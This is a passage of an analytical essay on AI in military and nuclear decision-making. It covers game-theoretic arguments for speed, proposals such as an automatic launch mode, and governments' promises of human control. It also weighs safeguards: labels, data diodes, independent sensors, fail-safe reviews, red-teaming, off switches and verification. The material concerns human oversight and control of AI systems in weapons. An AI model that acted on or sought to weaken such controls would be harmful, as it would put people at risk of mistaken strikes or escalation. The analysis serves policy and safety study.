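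The American officers seem to have responded differently, since their trust hardly changed when the description said that China or Russia also had the system. But an enemy's adoption of AI is a reason to need it and has little to do with whether it works, so officers can fully accept the argument from competition and still distrust the software they feel obliged to use.

The argument can also leave both sides worse off. The invented numbers in the table below show how well one army does in each case (higher is better).

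| | Enemy checks carefully | Enemy acts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Army checks carefully | 3 | 1 |
| Army acts fast | 4 | 2 |

Each army does better by one point if it acts fast, whatever its enemy does. Both therefore act fast and get 2 points each, although both would have got 3 by checking carefully. One army cannot fix this by slowing down alone, which is why supporters of wider use of machines consider appeals to conscience naive.

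Suppose that when both sides act fast, they add a small chance of a nuclear war that would lower each side's payoff by 1,000. If that chance is more than one in 1,000, the payoff of 2 falls below 1, and an army facing a fast enemy does better to check carefully. A state with missiles on submarines also gains little from retaliating a minute sooner. The argument from competition is therefore strong for hunting launchers on a battlefield and weak for deciding whether a nuclear warning is real. It is hardest to apply to the wars Ford describes, in which a quick conventional strike can look like the start of a nuclear attack.

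### Where they disagree

Almost everyone in this debate rejects giving a machine the authority to start a nuclear war. The main exceptions are Lowther and McGiffin, whose proposed automatic mode would respond to an incoming attack. Ford would consider autonomy only after all-out war had begun. The larger dispute is over what software may do before the decision to start a nuclear war.

| | AI that assesses | AI that recommends | AI that launches |
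|---|---|---|---|
| Shanahan | Might improve warning, but he doubts language models | Very wary where it speeds up nuclear decisions | No |
| Peters | Yes, to predict an enemy's reactions | Yes, as one input | No |
| Ford | Doubts that it can judge escalation | Yes, to tailor a president's options | Perhaps, once all-out nuclear war has begun |
| Lowther and McGiffin | Yes, to detect an attack | Yes, from responses the president has approved | Yes, in automatic mode |

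Promises to keep a human in the loop do not settle this because, as Lin points out, "the loop" might not include the assessment of early warning data.

People on both sides also want someone to check the software, but they seldom say how long each check should take. Ford quotes a report that Maven lets an operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. A supporter can fairly say that two minutes already allowed little checking, and a critic can reply that this doesn't justify allowing less.

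Few officers have named a standard that strike systems would have to meet. One of Lushenko's respondents wanted precision above 95 per cent from any system that had no human to hold accountable. If that means the share of strikes that hit the right target, a system that only just met the standard would hit the wrong one about once in 20 strikes.

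## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what could they achieve?

Since 2022, several nuclear-armed governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises concern the decision to fire. Safeguards for the assessments behind that decision exist mainly as proposals.

### What governments have promised

The oldest of these promises, made by the United States, Britain and France in 2022, has the broadest wording on nuclear weapons. They told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, that they would keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute,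 Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out that governments have not yet specified which actions this covers.

The word "informing" matters because an analyst who judges whether a flash on a satellite image is a missile launch is informing a decision on nuclear use. A broad reading of the promise would therefore include early warning and intelligence. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year used similar language about the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. But the wording leaves open how much the person has to do, since a colonel who forwards a model's warning with one click is also involved in informing the president.

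Biden and Xi used narrower wording in November 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary echoed this. The statement covers only the decision itself, not what leads up to it. Its main achievement was to include China, which had long resisted talks on nuclear arms.

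It is unclear whether Washington still stands by that statement. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, a blog post for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Getto (2026) writes that the Trump administration rolled it back. The post gives his own views and cites no source for the claim. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post still described the statement as a possible basis for more detailed talks.

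In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, summarises it as calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems and prohibiting AI from starting a strike by itself. "Prohibiting" is too strong, because such resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The site also claims that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development. It gives no vote count, so some of them may have abstained, which would signal milder opposition than voting against. If the claim is true, the objection is a little odd, because these governments' own promises are just as vague, although each government can interpret its own promise as it likes.

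By October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces, according to Su and colleagues. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces had said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", which leaves open the possibility of doing so later.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, and the two governments describe the result differently. The American account comes from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who spoke to CNBC the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Bessent also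 said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

These are three different rules. The first would cover a gun that picks its own targets to defend a ship. The last might allow thousands of autonomous drone strikes, as long as a person had ordered the campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

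In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that China and the United States should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The remark did not mention military decisions, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's opinion, with no sign that Trump accepted it. Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Trump had announced before that meeting that he did not intend to negotiate limits on AI.

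Bessent may still be right, since leaders often agree to more in private than their officials publish. Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. If one side later accused the other of breaking it, they would have no agreed text to refer to.

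| Commitment | What people must control or take part in | Does it cover machine assessment? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes, on a broad reading | Political promise |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Political promise, published by both sides |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command systems, as Pravda.Ru summarises it | Only if early warning counts as part of them | Recommendation |
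| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | Major military operations | No | Spoken understanding, not confirmed in the Chinese account |

The two governments have also discussed a more practical safeguard. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, which the White House said would meet by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Bessent said then that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such a system could help after an accident. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship in the spring, Washington could have told Beijing within minutes that a false report was to blame. Beijing might not have believed it, but it would have had an explanation other than a deliberate attack.

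### What American rules cover

The Pentagon sets a lower standard for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Su and colleagues contrast this with the Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Pentagon promises a human in the loop. The Pentagon avoids that term for conventional weapons because it suggests that somebody controls the weapon until impact, which is rarely possible.

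The word "appropriate" is vague, but the directive's limited scope is a bigger weakness. It covers only weapon systems, so it would not have applied to the software that reportedly recommended the school in Minab as a target. The Pentagon could extend the directive to any program that ranks targets, but Hegseth's January memorandum instead calls for removing obstacles in testing and certification.

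In 2023 members of both chambers of Congress introduced a bill to ban the use of federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". Such a law would be harder to undo than a president's promise, because a later president could not repeal it alone. It would probably rule out the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, but a president could still order a launch in response to a false software report of an attack. Kelly's bill on human responsibility addresses assessment more directly, because it would require records of the data used to select targets.

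Companies have also tried to set their own limits. According to Getto, the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to drop conditions that kept Claude from powering fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude removed from all military systems. Getto concludes that the limits should come from law, not from the Pentagon or Silicon Valley. As he describes it, the dispute was about weapons that act alone, so the conditions would not have stopped Claude from suggesting targets inside Maven, as it reportedly did in Iran.

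### Labels, records and explanations

The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship had no sign that a chatbot had identified its cargo. Shanahan's proposal that officials disclose any use of language models would address this directly and require very few resources.

The label on AI-assisted reports has to be specific, however. Suppose an agency uses AI in 900 of the 1,000 intelligence reports it produces each day, mostly to fix grammar or shorten paragraphs, but in 20 of them AI supplied a factual claim. Specialists can check 30 reports a day. If all 900 carry the same label, each of those 20 has about a 3 per cent chance of being checked. If the label distinguishes "AI identified the cargo" from "AI edited the text", the specialists can check all 20.

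Labels can also get lost. If a label has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each summary of a report, it has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five successive summaries (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). Software could attach the label to the claim so that the two are copied together, but that would not help when an officer repeats the claim aloud in a briefing.

A label might also lead officers to dismiss a correct warning. The West Point cadets followed advice more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, so people respond to labels. Stating how often similar findings have been right would be more useful than stating only that they came from a machine.

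Getto wants AI systems to give explanations that people can read before anyone acts on a recommendation, and he wants cleared officials to have access to the models' internal decision-making. But he also writes that large language models cannot explain their reasoning even to their developers, so his conditions, taken literally, would exclude them from military decisions altogether. Some critics would welcome that result, but anyone who proposes it should defend it as a ban. A weaker requirement, that every factual claim link to the document or image behind it, would be easier to meet. The analyst who asked about the ship's cargo could then have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest without knowing how the model worked.

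He also wants the armed forces to keep an auditable record of every use of AI in an operation and to publish records of decisions that killed civilians. Investigators could use these records to find where a system failed or whether an enemy had planted false data. Armed forces would resist publishing them, partly for good reasons, since a record detailed enough to expose a flaw would also help an enemy exploit it. An inspector general with access to secret files could do much of the investigating without publication. Either way, the records would mainly help with later strikes, so they may be of little use in a nuclear war, where there may be no later strike.

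### Keeping systems apart

Pravda.Ru lists some hardware safeguards, including physically isolating launch systems from the networks that run analytical AI and sending data to command centres only through one-way links called data diodes. Sensor reports could reach a command centre through such a link, but software there could not send anything back. Pravda.Ru also lists "two-key" systems, in which two people must act together to launch.

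These devices protect well against a machine launching by itself or one officer launching without authority, but not against a wrong assessment, because a false warning passes through a data diode as easily as a true one. Requiring two officers to turn separate keys would add little protection against such an error if both were relying on the same false information.

Independent sensors address that problem better, provided that they share almost no faults. A government could protect their independence by keeping at least two warning systems that share no software, training data or supplier, and by showing officers each sensor's report separately. AI could still combine the reports on a third screen. The main drawbacks are the expense of duplicate systems and the time needed to compare their reports.

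### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent reviews are repeated at intervals and examine how nuclear weapons and related systems might be used by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. The United States began one in 2022.

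According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines earlier reviewers' assumptions that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgement was central to every decision. The organisation also says that the people who build advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand the models.

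A review best addresses Shanahan's concern that errors spread between systems, because nobody is otherwise assigned to follow an AI output from a conventional targeting program to a president's briefing. The review would have to look well beyond the nuclear forces to find such a path. Reviewers could take a few real briefings and trace each claim back to its source.

If a review takes a year and the armed forces replace their models every three months, the finished review will describe models that nobody uses any more. Reviewers would do better to concentrate on things that change slowly, such as which systems feed which others, who can switch a model off, and whether officers can work without it.

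The main advantage of these reviews is that a government can start one without waiting for its rivals. Su and colleagues suggest that friendly nuclear states could also share methods for assessing AI risks. They see a precedent in cooperation over permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code. Outsiders would probably never see the results, so a review is more likely to make a government's forces safer than to reassure its rivals.

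### How much testing is enough?

Su and colleagues recommend thorough testing and regular reviews, with stricter standards for AI in nuclear-related systems. But rare failures are very hard to rule out by testing. To be reasonably confident that a warning system gives a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, the rate assumed earlier for a good sensor, engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of getting through *n* days without a false alarm would be 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000.

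They could simulate those days on a computer within hours. But a simulation includes only the events somebody thought to include, and the designers of the Thule radar had evidently not prepared it for the Moon rising over Norway. With large language models, engineers can easily run 30,000 prompts about crises, but often nobody knows the right answer to any of them.

Red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, is better suited to finding unexpected failures. A red team could feed a warning system data from an exercise, disguise a launcher, or ask a language model the same question in Japanese, as Touchent did. Any failure the team finds can then be addressed, but finding none may only mean that the team didn't think of the right test. Any update to the model also makes the result less reliable. Hegseth's target of putting new commercial models into use within 30 days leaves time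 for many automated tests but little for red-teaming.

One last technical proposal is an off switch. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, large technology companies promised what commentators called a kill switch for models whose risks became intolerable, and Su and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could prevent unintended escalation in nuclear systems. An off switch would be a sensible precaution for a drone, but switching off early-warning software in the middle of an alarm could leave officers with nothing to look at, unless they had kept separate sensor displays and practised using them.

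### Can anyone check a promise about software?

Arms control has traditionally dealt with things that inspectors and satellites can count, such as missile silos, which take months to build and are visible from space. Pravda.Ru notes that software has no such signature. The difference between a system that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be a single setting, which the owner could change soon after inspectors confirmed it.

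Full access to the code wouldn't solve this, and a government would be unlikely to grant it. The code that interprets missile warnings is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who understood it could learn how to fool it. Even with full access, inspectors couldn't know whether they had seen the only copy. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might falsely claim to have automated its retaliation, but it could just as easily claim falsely that a person was in control.

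Inspectors could examine a mechanical lock or a data diode without reading any code, although they could not rule out another route around it. Spies also sometimes learn how a command system works, as Americans eventually learned about Perimeter.

Governments can also agree on behaviour instead of software. Su and colleagues point to two agreements between Washington and Moscow, on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). Similar rules could govern how AI-enabled forces behave in tense situations. For example, a rule could require unmanned vessels to keep a certain distance from missile submarines. The other side could often detect a breach without inspecting the vessels' programming. Such rules would not affect analysis inside a headquarters, which no outsider can observe.

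States do not even agree on what compliance would mean. In talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has called any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" inappropriate, Britain holds that the degree of involvement should vary with the weapon and the situation, and the United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". The president in Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, who approves a set of responses in peacetime and then leaves the software to choose among them, could claim to have kept human control, and so could a president who has three minutes to approve a recommendation and no other information. If inspectors cannot agree whether these arrangements break a rule, they could not enforce it even with perfect access.

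### Is a vague promise better than none?

Some experts whom Su and colleagues quote think commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and governance to support them. Officials from states without nuclear weapons have said in private meetings that a focus on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their objections led the United States to drop a sentence on human control from its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other states' support.

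A vague promise can still change what governments do. Suppose a government would automate its retaliation only if it saw at least a 30 per cent chance that its rival had already done so. If a public promise by the rival lowers the government's estimate from 35 per cent to 25, the government will not automate, even though it does not fully believe the promise.

Promises also give officials and critics something to cite. When Ford saw some logic in autonomous nuclear warfighting, he felt obliged to admit that it would violate the position Biden and Xi had taken. The effect is small, but without that position he might have presented the idea as an ordinary technical choice. Governments may also sign a broad principle years before they could agree on the details.

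The promises that are easiest to get may also achieve the least. If leaders do not want to hand over the decision to launch, as AI Frontiers argues, they give up very little by promising not to. Armed forces do want faster assessments and recommendations, but existing promises barely restrict the use of machines to produce them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations without clear limits on which decisions must remain with people. He added that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and such scenarios would help negotiators decide what to limit.

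Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A rule on assessment might read: "No officer may report an attack as confirmed until two sensors with no shared software have detected it and a person has looked at each report separately." Rivals could not verify that a government followed this rule, but the government would have its own reasons to do so, since the rule protects it from starting a war by mistake. By the earlier figures, requiring two alarms would raise the chance of missing a real attack from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. A state whose submarines would survive the attack could accept this increase more easily than one that depends on launching its missiles before they are hit.
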